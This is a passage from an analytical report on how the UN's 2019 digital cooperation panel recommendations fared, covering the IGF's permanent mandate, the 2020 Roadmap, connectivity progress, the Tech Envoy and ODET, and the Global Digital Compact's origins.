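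Some participants in the consultation feared that a leadership group would damage the IGF's open, bottom-up character. They suggested giving the Advisory Group a stronger role instead, since people already trusted it. Other opponents expected large technology companies to dominate the new body. In March 2021 the Just Net Coalition, a network of groups critical of corporate power over the internet, published an open letter asking Guterres to drop the plan for this reason. More than 170 civil society signatories supported it.

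Some civil society groups opposed stronger leadership, but APC, in its comments on the options paper, wanted a stronger IGF with firm leadership and more resources. In early 2021, months after Guterres had proposed the high-level body, EuroDIG asked Europeans whether IGF Plus needed it at all.

The UN settled on a weaker version. In August 2022 Guterres appointed ten people to an IGF Leadership Panel. Five more members served because of their jobs, including the Tech Envoy and the chair of the Advisory Group. Vint Cerf, who had served on the High-level Panel, became chair. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, became vice-chair, as listed in Digital Watch's *IGF Leadership Panel Event*. The new body could give strategic advice and promote the forum's conclusions elsewhere, but it could not overrule the Advisory Group or decide policy.

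The critics were partly right about its membership. Cerf still worked for Google, and the other appointees included the head of the Emirati telecoms company e& and the director of a European telecoms lobby. But Ressa had spent years criticising Facebook, and Gbenga Sesan ran a Nigerian digital rights organisation. Technology and telecoms companies were well represented but did not have a majority, and the body had little power for them to capture.

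The IGF Leadership Panel listed strategic direction and a more visible forum among its successes. Its main product was "The Internet We Want", a framework for an internet that is open, inclusive, safe and trustworthy and respects people's rights. Few governments would openly oppose these goals, and the panel has not shown that the framework changed any particular law or company policy. Having prominent people speak for the IGF may still have helped when states had to decide its future.

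### The December 2025 review

Governments gave the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) a temporary mandate. According to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, the forum began in 2005, and governments renewed its mandate in 2010 and 2015. The second renewal lasted ten years, so they had to decide again whether to renew it at the 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society in December 2025.

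On 17 December the General Assembly adopted the review's outcome by consensus as resolution 80/173, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. Paragraph 99 made the IGF a permanent forum of the United Nations. India found the whole text unambitious, according to CircleID's *WSIS+20 a small light of hope in a darkening political landscape*. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* recorded continued tension between support for the multi-stakeholder model and concern for state sovereignty. The next high-level review is due in 2035.

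Most of the internet governance community was pleased. In *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* (2025), Israel Rosas of the Internet Society called the decision a significant victory. APC's overview of the outcome also listed the permanent mandate among the review's gains. The Internet Governance Project's *WSIS+20 the UN swallows the IGF* (2025) was much less enthusiastic. Its comment on another ten years of the summit process was "Yawn", and it described the forum's new status as part of a long struggle between states and everyone else.

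Both reactions make sense. A permanent forum can plan several years ahead and no longer has to work to secure its survival. But a permanent UN forum also depends on governments, which could later change how it works.

The Panel deserves only modest credit for the IGF becoming permanent. IGF Plus would have anchored the forum in the UN system, and the consultation showed that people preferred improving the IGF to replacing it. But the forum's mandate was about to expire, so governments would have had to take up the question even if Guterres had never appointed the Panel. They also left out the accelerator, incubator and help desk proposed in IGF Plus.

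The outcome also included steps to broaden participation, especially from developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *What the WSIS+20 outcome means for global digital governance* (2025). These steps cost money, both for delegates' travel from poor countries and for secretariat staff to run meetings between the annual ones. Afnic, which manages France's .fr domain, warned that permanence alone did not make the forum work and that its methods and funding still needed attention.

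Governments asked the ITU to set up a task force on financing, which is to report to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development in 2027. It appears to cover funding for digital development in general, a much larger problem than the IGF's budget. In their 2020 draft, Germany and the UAE warned that without "adequate and reliable financial resources" there would be no IGF Plus. They suggested matching pledges from companies, a membership fee with exemptions for poorer participants, and more money from the UN.

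## What did the 2020 Roadmap adopt, and which recommendations were carried out?

Guterres replied to the Panel in a 20-page report to the General Assembly, the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. He went through the Panel's recommendations in turn, describing the state of each subject, then listed what he wanted the UN, governments and companies to do. He put the Panel's own wording in the footnotes, so many readers probably knew its recommendations only in his version.

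### The round tables and their champions

The hundred or so replies to the Panel's report came from about one in five of the states and organisations that UN staff had contacted. Some of those who replied offered to lead the follow-up, which the staff organised in eight round-table groups. They chose the groups' champions for their experience, their earlier involvement with the Panel, and a balance of regions and sectors. The official text of the Roadmap only refers readers to a website for the participants, but the United Nations also published an illustrated edition with the names in an annex. Six of the groups matter here:

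| Group | Champions |
|---|---|
| Connectivity | Uganda, ITU, UNICEF (the UN children's fund) |
| Digital public goods | Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF, iSPIRT (an Indian technology think tank), UN Global Pulse (the UN's data innovation unit) |
| Inclusion and data | Mexico, UN Women |
| Help desks | ITU, UNDP (the UN's development programme) |
| Human rights | South Korea, the EU, Access Now, OHCHR (the UN's human rights office) |
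| Trust and security | Estonia, the Netherlands, Uruguay, Microsoft, the UN's disarmament office, Hochschild's office |

Several champions were already running programmes on their subject, so they could start quickly, but they also had an interest in the UN adopting their existing work. Facebook, which had no seat on the Panel, joined four of the groups. The co-chairs' organisations, Alibaba and the Gates Foundation, stayed involved by joining the connectivity group.

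In 2019 the Panel had presented internet access mainly as a means to development. By the spring of 2020 COVID-19 had closed schools and offices, and people without a connection could not study or work from home. According to Devex's *UN outlines plan to unite isolated digitalization efforts*, Hochschild said that universal connectivity should be the world's first, second and third priority. The pandemic also made the case for security more concrete. Guterres described cyberattacks on the World Health Organization and hospitals, and cited one email provider's count of over 18 million malware and phishing emails about COVID-19 every day for a week. He warned governments to protect privacy when they used tracing apps.

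The pandemic makes it harder to judge the Roadmap's effect, because governments had an urgent reason to expand internet access in 2020 whatever the UN advised.

### What a Secretary-General's report can commit anyone to

Like the Panel's report, the Roadmap binds no state or company. Guterres could instruct the UN Secretariat, which works for him, but he could only ask ITU or UNESCO for help, because each has its own member states, budget and elected head. The General Assembly had to approve any new money from the UN's regular budget. Guterres called on technology leaders to act and asked donors to consider paying for better data.

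In *Digital Roadmap*, Kurbalija sorted the actions by who had to carry them out and how firmly Guterres had promised them. Guterres wrote that he "will establish" a coalition on digital inclusion and "intend[s] to appoint" an envoy, but on security he promised only to explore "whether and how" to proceed. The wording was a poor guide to how quickly the UN would act. Guterres appointed the envoy within eight months, while UN staff were still designing the inclusion coalition after ten.

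Member states could have given the Roadmap more political weight by endorsing it, but ECOSOC (2022), the UN's economic and social council, only took note of it and the Panel's report in a resolution on the follow-up to the World Summit on the Information Society. The General Assembly decided in 2001 that "takes note" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. In the same resolution, the council took note "with satisfaction" of a different report, so delegates had a warmer phrase available. Such phrases are often routine, so the choice of wording shows indifference at most.

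### What Guterres kept, narrowed, dropped and added

The table leaves out AI and the three governance models.

| Panel, 2019 | Roadmap, 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: every adult has affordable access to networks, financial services and health services by 2030 | Every person has safe, affordable internet access by 2030, with use of "digitally enabled services" | Widened to children; finance and health no longer named |
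| 1B: a platform for digital public goods and pooled data | Support for an existing alliance; AI models added to the definition | Kept |
| 1C: policies to include women and marginalised groups | A coalition, a list of existing schemes and national action plans | Narrowed |
| 1D: common metrics in the annual reports of the UN, World Bank and others | Annual scorecards on inclusion | Kept, with no named publisher |
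| 2: regional and global help desks | A network to direct requests to existing providers | Narrowed |
| 3A: a review of how human rights law applies to new technology | Guidance on checking technology for risks to rights | Narrowed |
| 3B: social media companies work with others on rights concerns | An appeal to technology leaders to protect rights | Kept as an appeal, with less detail |
| 4: a global commitment on trust and security | A possible statement by states, which others could endorse later | Narrowed |
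| 5B: flexible regulation involving all stakeholders | No separate action | Dropped |
| Sustainability as a value only | A passage on the environment | Added |
| Child safety in general | A passage on child sexual abuse material | Added |

Guterres went further than the Panel in a few places. The Panel had asked social media companies to respond to complaints, but Guterres also criticised their reliance on advertising. He wrote that it encourages them to collect personal data and that changes to this model "will need to be considered". He also reported that UN human rights bodies regard blanket internet shutdowns as a violation of international law, whereas the Panel had discussed why a government might want one. On digital identity, he asked for informed consent, room for anonymity and acceptance of other forms of ID. But he left digital identity out of his list of actions, so it remained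 as marginal as it was in the Panel's report.

The passage on child sexual abuse material is the harder of the two additions to apply. An American clearing house had received reports of 70 million such items in 2019, and Guterres wanted companies to scan for them more thoroughly. Elsewhere in the Roadmap he accepted that people had legitimate reasons to want encryption. These positions conflict when a service uses end-to-end encryption, because the company cannot read the messages on its own servers. It would have to scan pictures on users' phones before they are sent, which many security engineers consider a backdoor. Guterres wrote that a solution was possible but did not describe one.

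On the environment, he cited a forecast that digital technology would use up to 20% of the world's electricity, a third of it in data centres. That now looks too high. In 2025 the International Energy Agency expected data centres to use just under 3% of global electricity in 2030, even after allowing for AI. Neither addition came with an action of its own, but the environmental one still had a result. In March 2021 the UN Environment Programme, UNDP and several partners launched a coalition on digital technology and sustainability, which published an action plan in June 2022. The UN's *Implementing the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2021) describes the coalition as a response to the Roadmap.

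### Internet access: the 2020 baseline and 2026

Guterres took his baseline from ITU's estimates for 2019, and ITU has published comparable figures every year since. IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026) reports the latest figures.

| Measure | 2019 estimate in the Roadmap | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people online | 53.6% | 76% |
| People offline | 3.6 billion | 2 billion |
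| Gender gap in internet use | 17% | About 6% (79% of men, 74% of women) |
| People within reach of a mobile broadband signal | 93% | 97% |

The share of people online rose by about 22 percentage points in seven years, somewhat faster than before, but the world is still not on course for the 2030 target. Connecting everyone would take another 24 points in four years, and the latest year's gain was two. At that rate, about 84% of people would be online in 2030. The gender gap widened between 2013 and 2019 but has since narrowed. Some of that improvement may come from better data, because ITU revises its old estimates.

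The poorest countries are much further behind. Only 32% of people in low-income countries use the internet, against 93% in high-income ones.

Guterres had complained that nobody had defined "affordable", and the Panel did not define it either. In April 2022 ITU and the Tech Envoy's office announced 15 targets for 2030, which ITU's *New UN targets chart path to universal meaningful connectivity* (2022) attributes to the connectivity group. They include internet use by everyone over 15 and, to define affordability, a basic broadband price below 2% of national income per head. A UN-backed commission on broadband had already endorsed that price limit for 2025. According to InfoCom's *ITU* (2026), the median price of mobile data worldwide is 1.2% of income, and small island states and landlocked developing countries got below 2% for the first time in 2026. In the least developed countries the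 median is still 6.1%.

Price probably matters more now than coverage. If 97% of people live within reach of a signal, only about 250 million do not. Most of the two billion people offline could therefore connect if they had a suitable phone, enough money, the skills and a reason to. National policy can change prices quickly. Guterres gave the example of Myanmar, where the price of a SIM card fell from $150 in 2013 to $1.50 in 2015 after the government opened the market to competition.

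The UN's influence is hard to see in the overall trend in internet use. ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026) reports that 15% of the world's people were online in 2005, a quarter in 2009 and half in 2019. Growth was unusually fast in the first year of the pandemic, when people needed the internet and the Roadmap had barely begun. The Panel and the Roadmap deserve more credit for defining the target than for bringing people online.

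### Giga and Partner2Connect

The UN's contribution is easier to see in two programmes. One is Giga, a joint project of UNICEF and ITU to connect every school to the internet. It maps where schools are and whether they are online, then helps governments find ways to pay for connections. By March 2021, 19 countries had joined, and pilot projects had connected almost 3,000 schools in Kenya, Sierra Leone, Kazakhstan, Brazil and the eastern Caribbean. By June 2022, Giga had mapped over a million schools and found that more than 40% had no connection, according to the UN's *Implementing the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2022). That is over 400,000 schools, more than a hundred times as many as the pilots had connected by March 2021.

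The mapping is useful because telecoms companies can't bid to connect a group of schools without knowing where they are. But Giga would almost certainly have existed without the Roadmap, in which Guterres described it as already under way. Its two parent agencies were two of the three champions on connectivity, which presumably helped get it into the Roadmap.

Partner2Connect is more closely tied to the Roadmap. ITU runs it as a register of pledges from companies, governments and charities to provide money, equipment or training for hard-to-connect places. By July 2022, ITU had collected almost 400 pledges from more than 200 organisations, worth over $25 billion. It had estimated that connecting the three billion people over the age of ten who were still offline would cost $428 billion, so the pledges came to about 6% of that. ITU later raised its goal for pledges to $100 billion by 2026.

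A pledge is much weaker evidence than a working connection. A telecoms company could pledge investment it had already planned, so the total pledged does not show how much of the money would otherwise have gone elsewhere. ITU's *P2C Action framework report* (2024) says that ITU developed the scheme with the Tech Envoy's office and in line with the Roadmap, the SDGs and the 2003–2005 summit. ITU has collected pledges at its conferences for years, and would probably have run a similar campaign without the Roadmap.

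Guterres also wanted a group of investors to consider a "financing platform", which would have gone beyond pledges. In April 2021 Giga was looking at a financing instrument for schools, but for everyone else ITU relied mainly on the register.

### Inclusion and metrics

The work on inclusion moved slowly. UN Women, Mexico and Canada began to develop scorecards on the social side of access, which governments could use to check their own progress. UN staff also planned to link organisations for different marginalised groups in a "network of networks", a phrase the Panel had used for the top layer of its distributed governance model. They mentioned neither the scorecards nor the network in their July 2022 account. The work may have continued, but neither had become prominent two years after the Roadmap.

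ITU's yearly figures meet part of Recommendation 1D, since they report women and men separately and cover most countries. But ITU was already publishing such figures before the Panel met, and the work that followed did not produce a common set of measures for other institutions to report.

### The Digital Public Goods Alliance

The Panel's strongest claim to influence is in digital public goods. In 2019 it said that people had no "go to" place to find open software and data. Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and iSPIRT then founded the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which Guterres described in the Roadmap as "responding directly" to that gap. The same four were also champions of the round table on digital public goods.

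The Alliance keeps a public registry to which anyone can nominate software, datasets, AI models or teaching materials. Reviewers check each nomination against a standard with nine requirements, including an open licence, clear ownership, good documentation, relevance to the SDGs, and steps to protect privacy and prevent harm. The standard uses the Roadmap's definition of a digital public good, which settles a complaint Global Partners Digital had made about the Panel's report, that people understood the term in different ways.

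By April 2021 people had submitted over 500 candidates for the registry. Approval is stricter than submission, and the registry still had well under 500 entries in 2025. One approved entry is DHIS2, a health data system from the University of Oslo that dozens of countries use to track disease. A health ministry that adopts it pays no licence fee but still has to pay for servers, training and staff who can adapt the code. Guterres had also written in the Roadmap that open software needs "support and additional investment" after someone finds it.

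By mid-2022 Germany and UNDP had joined the Alliance's leadership, and new members included India, Bangladesh, Rwanda, Uganda and the American aid agency USAID, which the US government closed in 2025. The United Nations reported "multi-million funding commitments" from an event that June but gave no total.

Norway's involvement is the main reason to doubt that the Alliance needed the Panel in order to exist. Norway had funded DHIS2 for years and was one of the Panel's donors, and Nikolai Astrup sat on the Panel as a Norwegian minister. The Norwegian government may have used the Panel to promote a policy it already favoured. iSPIRT had a similar interest, because its volunteers had helped to design India Stack, the Panel's main model for Recommendation 1B. On the other hand, four founders from such different places might not have joined forces without a UN report that gave them a common term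 and identified a gap to fill. In that case, there would most likely have been a few separate open-source programmes, each with its own criteria.

The data-pooling half of the recommendation made less progress. Guterres mentioned a framework for sharing data that UN Global Pulse ran with a McKinsey initiative and the non-profit The Future Society. UN staff did not report on it in either of their updates. A registry of open datasets helps people find data, but it does not combine patient records or poverty surveys from different countries, which is what the Panel wanted.

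### From help desks to a referral service

Guterres replaced the Panel's regional help desks with a network for digital capacity-building and a joint facility under ITU and UNDP. The facility would act as a "clearing-house", passing requests to organisations able to help.

With a help desk, a ministry drafting a data protection law might have received comments on its draft from a staff lawyer. With the clearing-house, the ministry would describe what it needed, perhaps through the UN's senior official in the country, and would be referred to a suitable agency, university or donor. This is cheaper because the UN does not need its own experts on every subject, but it works only if a suitable provider exists and has time. Guterres himself had written that providers tended to offer what they had rather than what countries needed.

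ITU and UNDP began by mapping existing training programmes. Their group's work plan, the United Nations' *Digital Cooperation* (2021), was more precise than the Panel's recommendation, with columns for deadlines, success criteria, cost and the organisation in charge. In April 2021 they were still designing the network. *Implementation of Outcomes of the World Summit on the Information Society* (Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, 2022) reported continuing progress on capacity-building that October, though UN staff had left both the network and the facility out of the July update.

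The staff did complete a separate internal list of the UN's own digital projects, with more than 500 entries from over 40 UN bodies. They also supported UN offices in individual countries, for example by helping to analyse Ghana's digital development. Governments could therefore get some help, but not through the regional desks that the Panel had asked for. Much of this work would probably have happened anyway, because ITU and UNDP already advised governments on technology and work on the list had started before the Roadmap came out.

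### Human rights guidance

The Panel had asked for a review in Recommendation 3A, but Guterres instead asked OHCHR to write guidance on "human rights due diligence", which means checking in advance whether a technology could harm people's rights. In early 2021 he launched an online hub that collects what UN human rights bodies have already said about digital matters. The hub partly replaces the review, since a judge or campaigner can look up existing interpretations, but it does not identify unanswered questions, which the Panel had wanted the review to do.

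OHCHR was still coordinating the guidance in July 2022, and Guterres issued the finished version in 2024. It concerns the UN's own use of technology. If a UN agency wants to register refugees by scanning their irises, its staff should first assess what could happen if the data leaked or a hostile government obtained it. The guidance does not bind a government that buys the same scanners. It is a safeguard for people who depend on UN agencies, but a small part of what the Panel had asked for.

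The Panel was only one source of this work. Guterres had published a separate "call to action" on human rights in February 2020 that covered new technology, and he launched the hub on the call's first anniversary. OHCHR would probably have written something similar for that initiative even without the Panel.

On Recommendation 3B, the UN could only appeal to social media companies, and the strongest duties came from legislators. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. This is close to what the Panel had wanted companies to do, though the Panel had not proposed a penalty. There is little sign that the Panel influenced the law, which followed years of debate within the EU.

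### Security: no statement, but a permanent forum

Guterres weakened the Panel's "Global Commitment on Digital Trust and Security" before states had negotiated anything. He suggested a broad statement by all member states, which companies and civil society could endorse afterwards. It would avoid the details of state conduct in cyberspace, because two UN groups, one made up of selected government experts and one open to every member state, were already discussing them.

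This sensibly avoided duplication but removed most of the commitment's purpose, because a general statement that trust matters would not have helped anyone apply the existing norms.

In April 2021 UN staff were still exploring the idea of a statement on digital trust and security with governments. Over 70 organisations and individuals had written to the President of the General Assembly to support it. The July 2022 update does not mention the statement, and states do not appear to have adopted it as a separate text. States had called digital trust and security a priority in their declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, and they addressed online safety again in the Global Digital Compact of 2024.

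The cyber talks achieved more. Both groups reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms of 2015. A new group, open to all states, met from 2021 to 2025. In its final report of July 2025, it agreed to set up a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, due to start work in 2026 with a yearly plenary and a group on helping countries build their defences. Separately, the General Assembly adopted a treaty against cybercrime in December 2024, which will enter into force once 40 states ratify it.

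None of this depended on the Panel. States created both groups in December 2018, six months before the Panel reported, after Russia and the United States put forward rival proposals. The cybercrime treaty began with a Russian-backed resolution in 2019. States did not give companies the role the Panel wanted for them either. In the 2021–2025 talks, any state could keep out a company or campaign group that lacked UN accreditation, and some did. Governments also make the decisions in the Global Mechanism. France's Paris Call of 2018 is still the closest thing to a commitment that both companies and states can join. The United States joined it in November 2021, but Russia and China have not.

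## How did a suggested Tech Envoy become a permanent UN office?

In Recommendation 5A, the Panel wrote that it understood the Secretary-General "may appoint" a technology envoy, which reads more like a report of a plan it had heard about than a recommendation. Guterres had already raised the idea in his 2018 strategy. The plan became firmer at each later step, and the envoy's job kept changing.

| Date | How firm the plan was | What the Envoy or office would do |
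|---|---|---|
| September 2018, strategy | "may consider appointing" | Support Guterres's outreach on new technology; no tasks listed |
| June 2019, the Panel's report | "may appoint" | Look ahead for problems, loosely coordinate the people working on them, support compliance with agreed norms, coordinate UN agencies' digital work, advise the Secretary-General |
| June 2020, Roadmap | "intend to appoint" in 2021 | Advise the UN's senior leaders on technology trends; act as advocate and "first port of call" for outsiders |
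| January 2021, appointment | Guterres names an Envoy | Lead the work on the Roadmap |
| January 2025, new office | The General Assembly approves it | The Roadmap's tasks, plus coordination across the UN and follow-up to the Global Digital Compact |

By 2020, Guterres had dropped the Panel's suggestions that the Envoy support compliance with norms and coordinate UN agencies. In the United Nations Roadmap, he promised only that "the Organization" would map its own digital functions and look for "room for consolidation". He may have wanted to avoid a dispute, since ITU and UNESCO answer to their own member states and could have objected to a coordinator they had not chosen. Coordination was added back within months because the Envoy could hardly lead the work on the Roadmap without it, but the work on norms was never restored.

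The Panel therefore deserves some credit for the Envoy's job description but very little for the idea of appointing one. In 2024, UN staff told the General Assembly's budget advisers that in 2018 Guterres had indicated "his intention" to appoint an Envoy, although he had written only that he might consider it.

### The first Envoy

Guterres chose the Envoy without an open call for candidates. Civil society groups had published a joint paper that asked for an open process and suggested criteria, but the UN did not follow their advice, according to Global Partners Digital's *Will the UN Step Up Transparency on the Tech Envoy Selection Process?*, whose authors had helped write the joint paper.

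On 22 January 2021 the Secretary-General named Fabrizio Hochschild, a Chilean who had spent most of his career at the UN. Many people regarded him as the architect of both the 2018 strategy and the Panel, and he had coordinated the follow-up to the Panel's report. On Twitter he called himself a relative newcomer to technology. According to CADE's *UN Secretary General appoints the Envoy on Technology*, he was to lead the Roadmap's implementation and complement the existing work of UN bodies.

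Five days later, Guterres put him on administrative leave. Reuters' *UN chief puts technology envoy on leave over harassment inquiry* (2021), citing three anonymous sources, reported that three women had complained to the UN's internal watchdog, accusing him of abuse of authority and harassment in 2019 and 2020. The Independent's *UN puts new tech envoy on leave after sexual harassment allegations* described the allegations as sexual harassment. The watchdog had begun its inquiry before Guterres announced the appointment. The UN's spokesman said Guterres had asked the investigators to prioritize the case.

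It still took about a year. In October 2021, with Hochschild on paid leave, PassBlue's *UN Signals That the Search for a New Tech Envoy May Be* (2021) reported signs that the UN was looking for a successor. Guterres then ended Hochschild's appointment. Lederer's *UN terminates tech chief after sexual harassment claims* reports that the spokesman gave no reasons because "the accountability process is confidential". Without published findings, outsiders cannot tell which allegations, if any, the investigators upheld.

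### Gill and the small office

Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, an Assistant Secretary-General responsible for policy coordination, served as acting Envoy in the meantime. The UN went almost 18 months without a permanent Envoy, while the Roadmap's programmes were supposed to be starting. The Roadmap probably drew somewhat less attention from governments because of the delay, but ITU, UNICEF and others ran most of the programmes and could continue without an Envoy.

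In June 2022 Guterres appointed Amandeep Singh Gill, who had been one of the two heads of the Panel's secretariat. In the UN's *Secretary-General Appoints Amandeep Singh Gill of India Envoy on Technology*, Guterres also credited him with helping to draft UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. Gill had been running a research project on digital health and AI in Geneva, and he started work in New York on 18 July. Both men Guterres chose for the post had helped create or run the Panel, so its proposals had a sympathetic official inside the UN whether or not governments cared about them.

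In Swissinfo's *If we stick to our traditional methods, technology outpaces policy* (2022), Gill said it was "natural" for the UN to want a focal point once digital issues had risen up governments' agendas. He thought that technology crosses borders and that the UN, where every country has a voice, could bring people together as a neutral host. He also wanted to look beyond treaties and conventions, which take a long time to negotiate.

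He had few people to do it with. On 30 November 2024 his office had 11 positions, two of them vacant, and three of the nine people in post were junior professionals. The figures come from the UN's *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), a report by the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, the experts who examine spending requests for the Assembly. The committee also listed the voluntary contributions that the office had received since January 2021:

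| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| European Union | $1,794,475 |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | $1,500,000 |
| A UN trust fund for digital cooperation | $583,938 |
| Japan | $321,197 |
| UNICEF | $274,268 |
| Switzerland | $200,000 |
| United Kingdom | $194,693 |
| Gates Foundation | $93,458 |
| International Organisation of La Francophonie | $39,752 |
| Total | $5,271,782 |

That comes to less than $1.4 million a year for an office with a global mandate. The EU and one American foundation provided more than 60% of the money. Melinda Gates had co-chaired the Panel, but the Gates Foundation gave less than 2%.

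### What regular funding changes

An office funded by donations can close when two or three donors lose interest. Donors can also restrict their money to projects they like, and a developing country that gives nothing may suspect that the office works for those who do. By contrast, the General Assembly approves the UN's regular budget, and every member state must pay a share based mainly on the size of its economy. An office on that budget does not have to raise money for salaries, and it answers to all the states that pay for it.

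The disadvantage is that those states then decide how large the office should be, which became clear as soon as Guterres asked.

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states asked for a proposal for an office that would build on the Envoy's. According to the UN's *Follow-up and review action 10*, they wanted details of its functions, structure, location, staffing and costs, and how its mandate would be renewed. In November, Guterres proposed an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) with 16 posts on the regular budget. Six would be existing jobs that donors had been paying for, including Gill's own, and ten would be new. He asked for about $2.7 million for 2025 and $3.4 million for 2026.

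The Advisory Committee supported the six conversions and opposed all ten new posts. It thought Guterres had not explained well enough what the policy and research staff would do, and it suggested starting small and reviewing the office's size in the next budget. It also recommended cutting the travel and consultant budgets by 10%, saving $25,000.

The Assembly's budget committee followed this advice, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*. The General Assembly approved the office on 24 December 2024 in resolution 79/258, and it opened on 1 January 2025. In its press release, the UN (2025) spoke of a "historic development" and a "strengthened mandate". The mandate was stronger on paper, but the regular budget paid for fewer people than the Envoy's office had employed a month earlier. Gill still had to find donors for anything more, and his staff had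 told the Advisory Committee that they could not assume existing donors would keep contributing.

ODET's subject matter has no clear limit either. The UN has no single definition of "emerging technologies", and member states asked for a flexible name and mandate so that the office could keep up with a changing field. This flexibility is sensible for an office that has to follow AI, but it also makes overlap with other agencies more likely, because almost any new invention could fall within ODET's remit.

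### Does the UN need another coordinator?

UN staff named a dozen bodies that already worked on digital cooperation, including ITU on telecommunications, UNESCO on ethics and education, UNCTAD on the digital economy, the World Health Organization (WHO) on digital health, and OHCHR on human rights. Most are based in Geneva. The Panel had complained of "overlaps and friction" among them, so a reader of its report might fairly ask why another office was needed.

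The UN also had several groups whose purpose was to coordinate these bodies:

- The Chief Executives Board, set up in 1946, brings together the heads of the UN's agencies. Its programme committee dates from 2000.
- The UN Group on the Information Society, set up in 2006, has 39 member agencies and follows up the information society summit. ITU provides its secretariat, with help from others in rotation.
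- A task team on science and technology for the SDGs, set up in 2015, has 47 members.
- A working group on AI, set up in 2020, relies on ITU and UNESCO for its staff.

UN staff told the Advisory Committee about two earlier mappings, one of the agencies' digital projects in 2021 and one of intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder forums in 2023. The committee still called in its report for a comprehensive map of the existing coordination arrangements and their gaps, to avoid "duplication and overlap". It wanted to know who coordinates whom, which neither earlier mapping had quite covered.

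The UN argued that it needed the office because no existing body had a broad enough mandate to coordinate work on the Compact. Its staff described ODET as an "honest broker" and promised "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical oversight". They had an interest in making this argument, but it has some merit. ITU and UNESCO run their own projects and sometimes compete over the same subjects and donors, so neither is ideal for settling disputes between them. An office under the Secretary-General with few projects of its own has less to gain from how those disputes are settled.

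The case for a single office is strongest for small countries. Suppose a health ministry wants to use AI to read X-rays. WHO can advise on safety, ITU on technical standards, OHCHR on patients' privacy and UNESCO on ethics. A large country has diplomats in Geneva and Paris who know whom to call. Every member state has a mission in New York, but some of the smallest have none in Geneva. An office in New York would save the ministry a lot of time by directing it to the right people.

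It is unclear whether ODET can do this with six core posts. Guterres had wanted a three-person coordination unit in Geneva, near the agencies, but the committee was worried about duplication and left only one post there. The two lost posts would have helped to deal with that duplication. Some delegations also wanted the office to be present in the global South, and the committee suggested using the UN's regional commissions, which the Panel had once imagined helping to run its help desks.

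The agencies have not lost much so far. ODET cannot give them orders, and ITU's *United Nations Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* shows that it is an ordinary member of the information society group that ITU serves. The UN's *Who we are* describes the office's role as "aligning diverse technical mandates" with the priorities of member states, which sounds more ambitious than facilitation. But with so little money and no authority over the agencies, ODET is more likely to be ignored than to take over their work. If it succeeds, it will probably be because the Secretary-General backs it when an agency refuses to cooperate.

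### The position in late 2026

Gill still led the office in October 2026, with the title of Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That month he attended a digital forum in Moscow, where Balasyan (2026) interviewed him for the Russian newspaper Kommersant in *Я не думаю, что ИИ способен уничтожить человечество сам по себе*. He called growing inequality the greatest risk from AI, and compared arguments about when particular risks will arrive to counting angels on the head of a pin. These priorities are close to the Panel's in 2019.

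The UN is short of money, mainly because the United States owes it billions of dollars. It has cut humanitarian and development programmes, is merging agencies and wants to drop hundreds of mandates, according to The Korea Times' *What will the next leader of the UN need* (2026). It is unclear how much this has affected ODET, but its move was badly timed, because it came to depend on member states' compulsory payments while the largest payer was behind with them. Losing one regular post would remove a sixth of the core staff the Assembly approved. The search for savings could help the office if governments decide they need a coordinator to sort out overlapping digital programmes, or hurt it if they decide the office itself duplicates other work.

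Guterres, who thought of the post and filled it twice, leaves on 31 December 2026. His successor should take over the next day, but the Security Council had not agreed on a candidate by its tenth straw poll on 30 November. Rebeca Grynspan led with 11 of 15 votes, though two permanent members opposed her, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). She heads UNCTAD, one of the Geneva bodies with digital work of its own, so she would know the agencies' side of the duplication argument first-hand.

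The UN Charter does not specify what happens if the Council cannot agree on a Secretary-General (Massoud, 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*). The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, has raised the possibility of "some type of caretaker or interim options" (Wagenheim, 2026, *UN secretary-general race still undecided after 10 straw polls*). A caretaker would probably leave Gill in place. A new Secretary-General could choose someone else to run ODET, but could not close it without the General Assembly, which created it.

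## How did the Panel's proposed global commitment become the Global Digital Compact?

In Recommendation 5A, the Panel suggested that the UN mark its 75th anniversary in 2020 with a "Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation" that would set out shared values, principles and objectives for a better system of cooperation. The Panel did not draft the commitment or say who should sign it. It also did not explain how the commitment would relate to the Declaration of Digital Interdependence at the front of its report, which already listed values for everyone to adopt.

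The timing was also difficult. The commitment was supposed to describe an improved system, but Germany and the United Arab Emirates did not present the results of the consultation on the three governance models until 3 September 2020, 18 days before world leaders met for the anniversary.

### What leaders agreed in 2020

The leaders adopted the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the commemoration of the seventy-fifth anniversary of the United Nations* (2020), which contains twelve commitments. The seventh is "We will improve digital cooperation", followed by about 120 words of explanation. The leaders wrote that technology offers opportunities but that people can misuse it to divide countries, undermine human rights and worsen inequality. They made a "shared vision on digital cooperation" and "digital trust and security" continuing priorities, promised safe and affordable access for all,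 and said the UN could provide a platform for all stakeholders to discuss these matters. They set no deadline, described no new system and included nothing for companies or civil society to sign.

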